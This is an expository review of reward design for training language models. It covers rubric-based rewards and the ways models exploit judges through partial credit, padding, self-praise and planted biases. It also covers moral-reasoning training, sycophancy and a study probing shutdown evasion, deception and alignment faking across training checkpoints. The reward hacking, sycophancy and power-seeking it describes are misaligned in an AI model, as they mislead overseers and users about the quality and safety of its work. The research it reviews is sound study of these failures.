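Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, assembled about 20,000 training prompts in medicine and as many in science. For each prompt, an OpenAI model read a reference answer and wrote a rubric. It labelled each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. During training, GPT-4o-mini judged which criteria each answer met. The reward was the weighted share of criteria met:

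$$r=\frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $c_j$ is 1 if the judge finds that the answer meets criterion $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $w_j$ is the weight of that criterion. RLVR is the special case in which the only criterion is that the answer passes the check.

One of the medical prompts describes a 65-kilogram man whose blood is dangerously acidic and asks how much sodium bicarbonate he should get in the first four hours. The reference answer calculates a total of 780 milliequivalents (mEq, a unit of dose) but recommends giving only about 150 at first, because correcting the acidity too quickly could harm him. The last column below shows the marks for an invented answer that also calculates 780 mEq but prescribes all of it within four hours.

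| Criterion (shortened) | Weight | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the right formula | 1.0 | Yes |
| Recommends about 150 mEq in four hours | 1.0 | No |
| Explains why the first dose is only partial | 0.7 | No |
| Shows the steps to 780, then notes the lower dose | 0.7 | No |
| Uses the patient's data correctly | 0.7 | Yes |
| Says the figures indicate severe acidosis | 0.3 | Yes |
| Avoids the pitfall of ignoring overcorrection | 0.9 | No |

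The answer meets criteria worth 2.0 out of 5.3, so its reward is 0.38. GRPO then compares this reward with those of the 15 other answers sampled for the prompt. If the judge marked the fourth criterion as met because of the steps to 780, without checking the criterion's second half, the reward would rise to 0.51.

Gunjal and colleagues also tried having the judge read the whole rubric and give the answer a single mark from 1 to 10. This method did best overall and avoids setting weights by hand, but the reason for an answer's mark is harder to see.

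### A fault that nobody listed

Suppose a parent asks how to care for a six-year-old with a fever, and the rubric has five equally weighted criteria. The answer should recommend fluids, recommend rest, give a correct dose of paracetamol, list the signs that call for a doctor, and use plain language. One answer meets the first four but is full of jargon. It also suggests aspirin if the fever persists, which is dangerous because aspirin is linked to Reye's syndrome, a rare and sometimes fatal illness in children. No criterion mentions aspirin, so the answer still scores 0.8.

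A second answer is safe, but it doesn't mention rest and uses jargon, so it scores 0.6. If these were the only two answers in the group, GRPO would give the dangerous one an advantage of +1 and the safe one −1.

Adding a sixth criterion, "does not recommend aspirin", only produces a tie, because both answers now meet four criteria out of six. If the new criterion counts double, the safe answer wins by 5/7 to 4/7. Whoever writes the rubric therefore has to foresee the fault and judge how serious it is compared with leaving something out. A paediatrician rating the two answers would probably notice the aspirin without being told to look for it.

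### Gains in medicine and science

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and tested it on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with physician-written rubrics, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions. The model trained with the best rubric method scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench and 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond than the one trained on a judge's overall mark without a rubric. These gains are relative, so a 31% gain would raise a score of 20 to about 26.

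GPT-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench answers, so part of that gain may come from learning what this judge accepts. GPQA-Diamond has an answer key, which makes the smaller gain there more convincing.

In a further experiment, they trained on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others:

| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's overall mark | 23.9% |
| Judge's mark after comparing with a reference answer | 31.7% |
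| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| Rubric written by a model from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Much of the benefit seems to come from the reference answer, since a rubric written without it did hardly better than comparing responses directly with it. The score was 37.2% with or without the model-written pitfalls. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that models are poor at predicting which mistakes matter. If so, automatic rubrics will be weakest at the task the aspirin example requires.

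Rubrics can also supplement an answer key. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics for mathematics that penalise spurious reasoning steps.

### Credit for criteria the model had not met

Several of the same researchers at Scale AI later examined how the method fails. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) distinguishes two problems. The judge may decide that an answer meets a criterion when it doesn't, or the judge may correctly apply a rubric that omits something important.

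To measure the judge's errors, they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science prompts, with either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers against the same rubrics, but the panel's grades played no part in training. At each checkpoint, 25 steps apart, the researchers looked at criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit and calculated

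$$\text{exploitation rate}=\frac{\sum w\,N\,J}{\sum w\,N}$$

where $w$ is a criterion's weight, $N$ is 1 if the credit is new, and $J$ is 1 if all three panel members reject it. If ten equally weighted criteria gain credit and the panel unanimously rejects four, the rate is 40%.

| Training judge | Subject | Agreement with panel before training | Exploitation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | 39% → 65% |
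| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | 63% → 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The rates for GPT-4o-mini need some care because a judge's random mistakes also show up as new credit, and they make up a larger share of it once real improvement slows. But random mistakes wouldn't explain why, in both subjects, the training judge's total score kept climbing while the panel's score levelled off. Larger models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same rise of about 25 points in medicine.

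Training with the weaker judge still improved the model. Its HealthBench score rose from 21.4% to a peak of 29.3% at step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450. With the stronger judge, the score reached 31.6%.

Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model classify all 53,447 false credits. In about a third, the judge gave credit when the answer met only part of a criterion that required several things, as in the bicarbonate example. In another third, it gave credit for something the answer only implied. In the rest, it accepted a related idea or a mention of the right topic in place of the specific claim. GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as many false credits as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions of each type were nearly identical for the two models.

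The researchers also found a warning sign that doesn't require a panel. They showed the model the rubric, had it write answers, and measured how probable those answers would be if the same model hadn't seen the rubric. This probability rose during training and peaked within 100 steps of the panel's highest score in all four runs, so a developer could use it to decide when to stop training.

In a check of this method, the untrained model scored 0.75 with the panel on medical prompts when it could see the rubric, but only 0.25 when it couldn't. Under the weaker judge, training never raised the score without the rubric above 0.38. The model could evidently produce most of the required content from the start, but it lacked information about which points the rubric would ask for. A model in that position can improve its chances of including them by mentioning more things.

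### Better by the rubric, worse without it

Mahmoud and colleagues then tested whether accurate grading was enough. They took the medical model trained with the stronger judge and had the panel compare its answers with the original model's. Judges using the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. When the same three models judged without the rubric, they preferred the original on 78.4%. Their average ratings, out of 7, show what changed:

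| Quality, judged without the rubric | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely cause of the decline is what the rubrics rewarded. About 90% of their weight went to things an answer should include, such as facts, disclaimers and formatting, and under 9% to errors or unwanted content. During training, answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. The share of "include this" criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of "avoid this" criteria it met fell slightly. The researchers point out that this is a correlation. They didn't retrain the model with a more balanced rubric to see whether the decline would disappear.

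The judges' instructions make the reversal look somewhat larger than it might otherwise. The judges had to prefer a short accurate answer to a longer one with several errors, and to score factual correctness by the number of false claims, so an answer three times as long with the same error rate would lose marks. Answers that met more of the "include this" criteria tended to contain more false claims, but not a higher proportion of them. Three false claims are still worse for a patient than one, and few people want an answer padded to nearly three times its length.

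The effect was also weaker on HealthBench, whose rubrics give more weight to avoiding faults. The overall rating fell by 0.24 points there, compared with 1.02 on the prompts that came with the training rubrics. This fits the researchers' explanation, although the two sets of prompts differ in other ways.

### Biases planted in a judge

Real judges have many biases at once, so it is hard to tell which one a model is exploiting. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted one bias at a time. They added a bonus of 0.5 to an ordinary rubric score whenever a second judge found a chosen feature in the answer, and tracked the score and the bonus separately. They trained Qwen3-4B on instruction-following tasks and on HealthBench, testing four planted biases for each.

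In six of the eight runs, the total reward kept rising while the score without the bonus stalled or fell. The researchers suspect that in the other two runs the rewarded feature was too rare for the model to find in time. The odds ratio in the table compares how common the feature was in good and poor answers during the first 60 steps. A ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in good answers.

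| Rewarded feature | Task | Odds ratio | Step when exploitation began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blessings | HealthBench | 1.02 | 68 |
| Certain words | HealthBench | 0.91 | 91 |
| Certain words | Instructions | 1.09 | 116 |
| A set format | Instructions | 0.86 | 301 |
| Self-praise | HealthBench | 0.57 | 460 |
| Self-praise | Instructions | 0.53 | 478 |

The model generally found a bias sooner when good answers already tended to have the favored feature, because ordinary training was then reinforcing it too. Six runs are few, but the pattern is plausible. It means a short test run could show no problem simply because the model had not yet learned that praising its own answer raised its score.

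Training on HealthBench without a planted bias raised the score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1. On a test of following instructions, the corresponding model trained with the bonus fell from 31.7 to 23.7. Yet that model's score on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark graded by an AI judge, rose slightly from 10.3 to 10.5. The model trained without the bias scored 8.5, so someone who relied on Arena-Hard to choose between the two would have picked the wrong model.

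### Leaving out criteria at random

A model that opens every answer with a bulleted summary may always earn credit for "well organised", whatever the summary contains. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by removing a random 30% or 50% of the criteria from the reward at each training step. The same criteria are removed for all answers to a prompt so that their scores remain comparable.

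Suppose one answer beats the group average by 1 point on a single criterion, and another beats it by 0.1 on each of ten criteria. If each criterion has a 50% chance of dropping out, both keep an advantage of 0.5 on average, but the variance is 0.25 for the first answer and 0.025 for the second. Training therefore gets a noisier signal from a trick that satisfies one criterion than from broad improvement. The researchers offer this as an intuition and don't claim to have shown that it is the mechanism.

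They trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a stronger judge to track quality on separate prompts. For the eight-billion-parameter model, the stronger judge's scores were:

| Training | Medicine, best | Medicine, late average | Science, best | Science, late average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full rubric | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| Half the criteria dropped | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

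Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. Stopping the ordinary science run at its peak would have given a developer a much better model than dropout produced late in training, but finding the peak requires regular grading by a judge that costs about 20 times as much.

The medical gains are also less certain than the science gains. The largest medical gain was three points, for the four-billion-parameter model, which averaged 26.2% late in training with dropout and 23.2% without. When the researchers repeated the dropout run, the average was 23.1%, and the gain disappeared. They ran nearly every other setting only once. In science, dropout helped at all three model sizes, by two to seven points.

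Rubrics often contain the same requirement twice in different words. If each copy has a 50% chance of being dropped, both are dropped only 25% of the time, so the researchers also tried dropping similar criteria together. This added between 0.8 and 2.8 points, but the 2.8-point gain is relative to the disappointing repeat run.

### Attacking the rubric before training

Another remedy is to find missing criteria before the model in training can exploit them. In *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one AI agent writes an answer that meets every criterion but contains a serious fault. For example, the answer might correctly name Paris as the capital of France but place it in Asia, which would lose no marks if the rubric covered only the capital. A separate judge confirms that the fault is real, and another agent revises the rubric until the bad answer loses marks. The process runs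 for up to seven rounds.

The researchers tested the repaired rubrics on pairs of answers in which one was already labelled as better. The rubrics gave the better answer the higher score on 77.1% of pairs, compared with 74.0% for the best competing method and 70.1% for rubrics written in a single attempt. When a model only described possible faults, without writing a faulty answer, the figure was 71.7%. The attacks didn't make the rubrics much longer. On one benchmark, the average number of criteria rose from 4.4 to 4.7.

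The researchers used the rubrics to train three small Qwen models and had GPT-4.1 grade the results. The repaired rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons, though often by less than a point. The researchers call their evidence that the method reduces reward hacking indirect, because it rests on gains that persisted after they controlled for length and style.

This approach would probably catch the aspirin, because most language models can identify the danger. But it can't add a criterion for a fault that neither the attacker nor the confirming judge detects.

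### Who supplies the standard

Developers used AI judges in training before these rubrics existed. In 2022, Anthropic introduced constitutional AI, in which people wrote a short list of principles and a language model compared answers against them. The model's choices replaced human ratings of harmlessness, but people still rated helpfulness. Mahmoud and colleagues trace rubric rewards to this method. The main change is that each prompt now has its own criteria, whereas constitutional AI used one general list for all prompts.

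Several parties set the standard in the experiments by Gunjal and colleagues. Experts or stronger models wrote the reference answers, OpenAI's models turned them into criteria, the researchers chose the weights, and GPT-4o-mini decided what counted as meeting a criterion. The weights also involve value judgements. The bicarbonate rubric gives slightly more weight to knowing the formula than to avoiding overcorrection, and a hospital might well want the reverse.

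A written rubric has an advantage over a rater's unstated preferences because a doctor can read it and object to a particular line. But with 20,000 prompts and about seven criteria for each, people are unlikely to check more than a sample.

### Shared errors and agreement with experts

If the judge and the model in training share a misconception, the judge will reward it, much as a majority vote would. None of these studies directly measured how often this happens. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work showing that language models tend to favour text they wrote themselves. Weak and strong judges also gave false credit in nearly identical patterns, which suggests that changing the judge may reduce errors without making them more varied.

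The best evidence on how well AI judges agree with humans comes from Mahmoud and colleagues. They compared AI judges' decisions with those of medical and science experts, who had marked about 3,200 criteria in each subject as met or not met. They measured agreement with macro-F1, which weights recognising passes and recognising failures equally and is 100 when agreement is perfect.

| Judge | Medicine | Science |
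|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 76.3 | 74.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 80.2 | 80.1 |
| The three panel members | 79.7–80.9 | 79.4–81.3 |

Scores around 80 are within the range other studies report for agreement between human graders, so the panel is a reasonable substitute for an expert on this task. But GPT-OSS-120B did about as well as the panel, so the case for calling the panel a stronger reference depends on how its members perform as a group and how often they agree. In a separate test, each member matched the majority of the other two on 95–97% of criteria. Such high agreement could mean that the models were all correct or that they made the same mistakes.

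GPT-4o-mini scored only four to six points below GPT-OSS-120B against the experts' labels, yet it gave about seven times as many false credits during training. As with other checkers, a judge's accuracy on ordinary answers poorly predicts how reliable it will be in training. The answers the experts marked came from older GPT-4 models, which had not trained against any of these judges.

Most of the findings on both sides are limited by their reliance on an AI judge, including the decline in the medical model, the benefit of dropout and the gains from repaired rubrics. Comparing two models under one judge removes any bias that applies equally to both, but not a bias for or against long, heavily formatted answers, because training changes the length and format. Physicians could settle whether the medical model really got worse by comparing a few hundred of its answers with the original model's,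 without knowing which model wrote which. Mahmoud and colleagues don't report such a comparison.

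## Studies of moral judgement and values

A program can check a sum against an answer key, but philosophers disagree about whether moral questions have correct answers and what would make one correct. Researchers have trained models on moral dilemmas anyway, using other models as judges. Some of the trained models met more of the criteria that moral philosophers had written. In another experiment, a model's verdicts became much steadier, but its judgement didn't improve, and it accepted users' accounts of a situation more readily.

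### What would make a moral answer correct

Suppose a friend has cooked an unappealing meal to show that she cares, and her guest asks a model whether to force himself to eat it. Moral realists hold that there is a fact about what he should do, which doesn't depend on what anyone thinks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* lists three opposing views:

- Noncognitivism: calling the guest's pretence wrong expresses an attitude and doesn't state anything that could be true.
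- Error theory: moral claims do try to state facts, but no such facts exist.
- Non-objectivism: moral facts exist but depend on minds, for instance on what people approve of or would approve of after reflection.

If moral realists are right, inconsistent answers show that a model has made a mistake, but not which answer is wrong. If a model tells one guest to eat the food and another in exactly the same situation to decline it, at least one of them has received bad advice. Training the model to give both guests the same advice removes the contradiction, but both may then get the wrong answer.

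If values depend on human attitudes, a language model starts with some relevant evidence, because it learned from what people wrote. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* notes, people often make moral claims to express emotions or serve their own interests. Training a model to agree with itself makes its most frequent claims more frequent, but adds no new evidence about anyone's attitudes. A model can also be wrong about values even if people created them. The encyclopedia gives the example of cars, which exist only because people designed them, although a mechanic can still be mistaken about what is wrong with one.

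On the other two views, consistency can make a model's advice more predictable but cannot make it true. The developer would still have to decide which attitudes the model should express, or which moral claims are useful.

### Reflective equilibrium and the charge of fiction

In 1971 the American philosopher John Rawls described a method called reflective equilibrium, which people can use without settling this dispute first. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, it is the dominant method in moral and political philosophy. A person starts with her considered judgements, the ones she makes when she is well informed and calm, and has nothing to gain from the answer. She looks for principles that explain those judgements and extend them to new cases. Where a principle and a judgement conflict, she revises one of them, and she repeats this until they fit.

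The guest might start with the judgement that it is fine to praise a friend's bad cooking and the principle that deceiving people is wrong. He could reconcile them by narrowing the principle to forbid only deception that the other person would object to on finding out. That permits surprise parties, but he must still ask whether this friend would rather know the truth about her cooking. If she would, he may have to give up his original judgement. In the "wide" version of the method, which Rawls preferred, he would also consider rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and relevant findings from fields such as psychology.

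The philosopher Richard Brandt argued that a person's confidence in her starting judgements is no reason to think them credible. Her principles and judgements could fit together perfectly and still be false. Someone might start from the considered judgement that morality requires killing at random and build a coherent system around it.

Defenders reply that the method starts from judgements made under good conditions and tests each one against every available argument. Catherine Elgin adds that these initial judgements tie the result to something outside the system. Someone who still believed in random killing after applying the method would resemble a scientist who follows scientific procedure but never gives up creationism. The comparison implies that the method can fail when the starting point is bad enough. The defenders' reply is still a good one for most people, who have spent years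 dealing with others and hearing their objections.

Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium is a much weaker defence of a model trained only to be consistent. A majority-vote reward makes the model's answers agree with each other, but it doesn't pick out considered judgements or introduce new arguments. Norman Daniels, who developed the method further, required a person's background theories to rest on something other than the judgements behind her principles, since otherwise the theories add no support for those principles. More votes from the same model don't meet this requirement because they come from the same beliefs.

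### Rewarding a model for arguing well

Training a model on arguments might provide what training on votes lacks. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) tested whether a model that learns to argue better about moral questions also learns to judge better. The Google DeepMind researchers collected 185 dilemmas from four classic novels. A large model translated each dilemma into logical constraints, and a solver checked that a person could fulfil either of two duties but not both. The researchers paired each of the 156 dilemmas that passed with five ethical theories, such as utilitarianism and care ethics, which gave 780 prompts.

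A small version of Google's Gemma 4 wrote eight arguments for each prompt, then judged all 28 pairs of them in both orders. If it chose a different argument when the order changed, the pair counted as a tie. The arguments that won most often received the highest rewards, with a deduction for length.

The judge was reasonable to begin with. On 15,000 pairs of arguments that people had written and rated, it agreed with the human preference 78.5% of the time when it gave the same verdict in both orders. Where people's preferences were strongest, it agreed 93% of the time. The researchers then compared the model before and after training on three other tests:

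| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Changes its verdict when the options swap places (ambiguous dilemmas) | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Gives indirect advice | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Sides with whoever tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the user's framing of the problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Picks the right moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

Steadier verdicts are worth having, since even professional philosophers' judgements vary with the order in which they read the cases, according to research cited by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. But this model became steadier and more direct without getting better at the tasks that tested its judgement. It used "must" and "should" far more often. In nearly half of the quarrels it still sided with whichever party was telling the story, a habit that self-judging left almost unchanged.

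De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching a verdict will base it on the easiest premise available, which is whatever the user has just said. They didn't test this explanation directly. Consistency was also easy to get without training. With four carefully chosen examples in the prompt, the original model changed its verdict in only 2.1% of cases, but it accepted the user's framing in 29% of posts.

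The experiment used one small model and trained each version only once. The fable test also assumes that each fable has a single correct moral. The results still show that consistency can improve while judgement does not, though another reward might improve both. The solver can confirm that two duties conflict, but it can't help with the hardest part, which is deciding which one matters more.

### Grading moral reasoning with experts' criteria

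People can defend different conclusions about a dilemma, so another approach is to grade the reasoning rather than the conclusion. *MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,000 scenarios. In some, a person asks for advice, and in others, an AI system has to act on its own. The researchers recruited 53 experts in moral philosophy, nearly two-thirds of them with doctorates. For each scenario, one expert wrote at least 20 criteria and another reviewed them. Each criterion has a weight from +3 (critically important) to −3 (critically harmful). A response gets full marks if it meets every positive criterion and no negative one.

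The criteria cover five aspects of moral reasoning. The largest share, 39%, concerns whether the model identifies the relevant considerations, and 24% concerns whether it weighs them logically. The other three aspects are clarity, helpfulness and avoiding harm. In a scenario about AI chess tutors, Gemini 2.5 Pro missed that students who relied on a tutor might think less independently and so play worse in tournaments.

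Two groups of experts wrote high-quality arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 of the dilemmas, to check that the criteria didn't favour one side. The two sets of arguments scored 0.53 and 0.55 on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Because the criteria are even-handed, a high score doesn't show that a model reached the right conclusion, if there is one.

The researchers tested 14 reasoning models from 2025 and used GPT-OSS-120B to grade their reasoning traces. In the paper's table, the traces satisfied an average of 81% of the criteria on avoiding harm but only 48% of those on logical reasoning. The paper's text gives somewhat lower figures. Skill in mathematics and programming did not predict the scores, whose correlations with a programming benchmark, two general benchmarks and the AIME 2025 mathematics test were all between −0.25 and 0.22.

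This is only a weak reason to doubt that gains from RLVR in mathematics carry over to moral reasoning. With 14 models, a measured correlation of 0.2 is compatible with a true value from about −0.4 to 0.7. Developers of the closed models also tend to release only summaries of the models' traces, which may leave out considerations that the full traces contained. Smaller models often beat larger ones from the same family, perhaps because they wrote out more of their steps. Chiu and colleagues found that correcting for length partly reversed this, so the uncorrected score may depend heavily on how much a model writes down.

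### RLVR on moral dilemmas

In *Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?* (March 2026), Zhang, Liu and colleagues turned these criteria into a reward. Having GPT-5 grade every answer would have cost too much, so they built a cheaper judge. They sampled answers from several models, had GPT-5 mark them against the criteria, and fine-tuned a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model to reproduce the marks. The small judge agreed with GPT-5 87% of the time on ordinary dilemmas, but only 69% on questions that require reasoning within a named ethical theory.

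The reward is the weighted share of positive criteria that an answer meets, minus the weighted share of negative criteria that it triggers. An answer that earns 70% of the positive weight and triggers 25% of the negative weight gets 0.45. Fewer than a tenth of the criteria describe faults, but this formula gives faults as a group the same weight as merits. This weighting may discourage the padded, error-prone answers that Mahmoud and colleagues found after training on medical rubrics.

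The researchers wanted to know whether moral questions need a different optimiser. Most methods push a model towards whichever answer scores highest. FlowRL instead tries to match each answer's probability to its reward $r$, making the probability proportional to $e^{\beta r}$. If three answers earn 0.8, 0.7 and 0.2 and $\beta$ is 5, their target probabilities are about 60%, 37% and 3%, so a good second answer survives. Zhang and colleagues expected this to suit questions with several defensible answers. They trained two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and scored them on a scale from −1 to 1:

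| Method | Dilemmas, Qwen | Dilemmas, Llama | Theories, Qwen | Theories, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| PPO | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| GRPO | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| REINFORCE++ | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| FlowRL | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| DAPO | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.74 |

Every method raised the scores, and DAPO, which seeks the highest reward, did best throughout. The researchers conclude that aligning a model with human values doesn't inherently require methods that preserve variety. The results support a narrower conclusion, because FlowRL, which is designed to preserve variety, beat PPO and GRPO in every column. DAPO is also an imperfect example of a method that doesn't preserve variety, because it modifies GRPO to let rare tokens gain more probability in each update, partly to keep answers diverse.

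The researchers also compared 500 high-scoring answers to each of several questions. Answers to mathematics problems fell into several clusters, while answers to moral dilemmas bunched together. In one dilemma, a brand offers a fashion blogger career opportunities in return for a positive review of a poor dress. Six answers from models trained with three different methods all recommended writing an honest but constructive review and speaking to the brand privately.

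Zhang and colleagues think that good moral answers cluster around a few ethically appropriate approaches. That may be true in the blogger's case, where the compromise is sensible. But the experts who tested MoReBench wrote equally high-scoring arguments for opposite conclusions, so the criteria allow disagreement. The narrow range of answers could come from the models, which learned from similar text, or from the judge. The software that mapped the answers may also be more sensitive to their subject than to their conclusions.

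No person rated the answers during this training, but the reward still depended on human and model judgement. Philosophers chose the criteria and weights, GPT-5 determined what counted as meeting them, and a much smaller model imitated GPT-5's judgements. The imitation was least accurate on the ethical theories, so the large gains there need the most caution.

Other designs use even less outside judgement. In *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026), a mathematical answer that matches the key earns 2.5 points. For moral questions, the model in training judges whether its own answer meets the criteria in the dataset. The answer earns the same 2.5 points if the model assigns "yes" at least about 2.7 times the probability of "no". This reward can therefore reflect a correct answer in mathematics but the model's confidence in its own answer on moral questions.

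### Signs of power-seeking during RLVR

Reinforcement learning might also change a model's values when the training contains no moral questions. Instrumental convergence is the hypothesis that capable agents with very different goals would seek the same means, such as resources and protection from shutdown, because these help with almost any goal. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, October 2026) looked for such tendencies in OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open model whose developers released copies from many points in its training. The developers first fine-tuned the model on examples, then used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally applied RLVR.

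The researchers gave 16 of these copies the same 76 prompts, which covered evading shutdown, hacking, self-copying, hiding unwanted behaviour, pretending to be aligned and deception. GPT-4o scored each response from 0 to 1 for signs of the behaviour, and a score of at least 0.5 counted as positive. Gemini 2.0 Flash also scored the same responses.

| Stage of training | Positive responses out of 76 | Share | Agreement between judges |
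|---|---|---|---|
| After fine-tuning | 19 | 25.0% | 75.0% |
| After DPO | 29 | 38.2% | 64.5% |
| RLVR, step 200 | 35 | 46.1% | 55.3% |
| End of RLVR | 9 | 11.8% | 88.2% |

Alparslan and colleagues describe an early rise followed by a fall below the starting level. The rise during RLVR is doubtful because it amounts to six prompts, and the judges agreed on little more than half of the responses at that point. The fall is more convincing. Compared with the fine-tuned model, the final model stopped giving positive responses to 13 prompts and started giving them to three, a split that chance would produce about 2% of the time. RLVR began from the DPO copy, so the fall during RLVR was larger, from 29 prompts with positive responses to 9. In a 32-billion-parameter version, the count fell from 27 after fine-tuning to 17 at the end.

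One possible reason is that extra resources and deception are of little use to a model in getting a mathematics answer right. The researchers caution that the tendency might instead remain but show up less often in what the model writes. The 1,024-token limit on responses could also have contributed, because if RLVR lengthened the traces, more of the later responses may have ended before the model stated a plan. Counting the unfinished responses at each stage would test this.

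The prompts also encourage the behaviour they measure. One is a question about how the model would handle climate sceptics at a conference, including any steps that "humans may not immediately notice". Neither a positive nor a negative response to such a prompt establishes whether the model has a goal of its own. The researchers warn against treating their result as evidence that RLVR makes models broadly safe. Their result is compatible with the behaviour of Anthropic's Hacker-Opus, which attacked outside systems after training in exploitable environments but showed no sign of self-preservation.

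### Why approval is not correctness

In *AI Language Model Rivals Expert Ethicist in Perceived Moral Expertise* (2025), Dillion, Mondal and colleagues had Americans rate moral advice from GPT-4o and from The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. Participants rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. The result shows that people can find a model's moral advice at least as persuasive as an expert's, but it is little evidence about training without raters, because OpenAI used human feedback to train GPT-4o.

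Readers who call advice correct are reporting how it seems to them. If a columnist notices an obligation that most readers overlook, his answer may be better and still get lower ratings. For a moral realist, popularity is at best indirect evidence that advice is correct. Approval matters more if values depend on human attitudes, but even then, arguably only considered attitudes count. Someone asking about his own quarrel stands to gain from hearing that he is right, so his approval fails one of Rawls's conditions for a considered judgment.

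The available measurements also suggest that the responses people approve of are not always the better ones. Chiu and colleagues found no clear relationship between models' MoReBench scores and their rankings in Chatbot Arena. Users' votes in the Arena tended to favour agreement with invalid moral claims. Sycophancy can also affect users beyond the conversation. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues cite an experiment in which a single sycophantic exchange made people less willing to repair a conflict.

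### Disagreement and the single reward

Two people who conscientiously follow Rawls's method of reflection can still reach conflicting principles. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, T. M. Scanlon advises finding where they diverged and asking whether either made a worse decision there. If neither did, their views may be equally justified. A developer who trains on a single reward still has to assign one number to each answer.

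Suppose 60% of people favour answer A to a dilemma and 40% favour answer B, and the reward for each answer is the share of people who favour it. If a model starts by giving each answer half the time, ideal training multiplies the odds of A by $e^{(0.6-0.4)/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is again the weight of the penalty for drifting. The model ends up giving A 88% of the time with $\beta=0.1$ and 98% of the time with $\beta=0.05$, so training turns a modest majority into near unanimity. The effect is the same whether the rewards come from human ratings, an expert rubric or an AI judge, provided the numbers are the same. Adding more raters would only measure the 60% more precisely.

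A method such as FlowRL would preserve more of B. But if each user gets whichever answer the model samples, people who favour B will often get A and vice versa, so this approach doesn't respect anyone's values in particular.

Developers could instead train a model to follow a chosen moral framework. *MoralReason* (An and Du, 2025) reports that reinforcement learning on reasoning can do this and that the model applies the framework to new scenarios. Someone still has to choose the framework. Users could choose it for personal advice, but it is less clear who should choose when the advice affects other people, such as the other party in a quarrel.

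Rawls's later work offers another possibility, an overlapping consensus, in which people with different religions or philosophies accept the same political principles for different reasons. A training reward could cover only such shared principles, for instance by penalising advice to defraud someone. Many personal dilemmas are not covered by such principles, so the model's answers to them would depend on its other training.

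MoReBench's criteria reward a fair account of the considerations, which avoids choosing a conclusion, but someone still has to decide whose considerations count. About 83% of the benchmark's experts came from the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada, and its five ethical theories all belong to the Western tradition. The DeepMind dilemmas came from nineteenth-century Western novels. Experts from other traditions might list different considerations, or give more weight to duties to parents and elders.

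Human ratings at least let a developer see disagreement, because raters who disagree record different ratings. In MoReBench, a second philosophy expert edited the first expert's criteria, which merged their views into one list. A judge trained on GPT-5's verdicts then gives a single answer for each criterion, and the resulting reward doesn't show where the experts disagreed.

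## Observations of models in use

Companies train their commercial models on a mixture of checked rewards, human feedback and AI judges, so watching such a model can't show which of these produced its behaviour. Outsiders rarely know the proportions either. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released in September, describes training in a few general sentences. It says that reinforcement learning teaches the model to think before answering, try different strategies and recognise its mistakes, but it doesn't break down the rewards.

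Observing the systems people use can show whether faults found in small experimental models also appear in them, and how serious those faults become. Cheating is the easiest fault to look for, because evaluators can compare what a model did with what the task allowed. NIST, the US standards institute, advises evaluators to watch for loopholes in their own tests, since the models they assess may have had chances to learn reward hacking during training.

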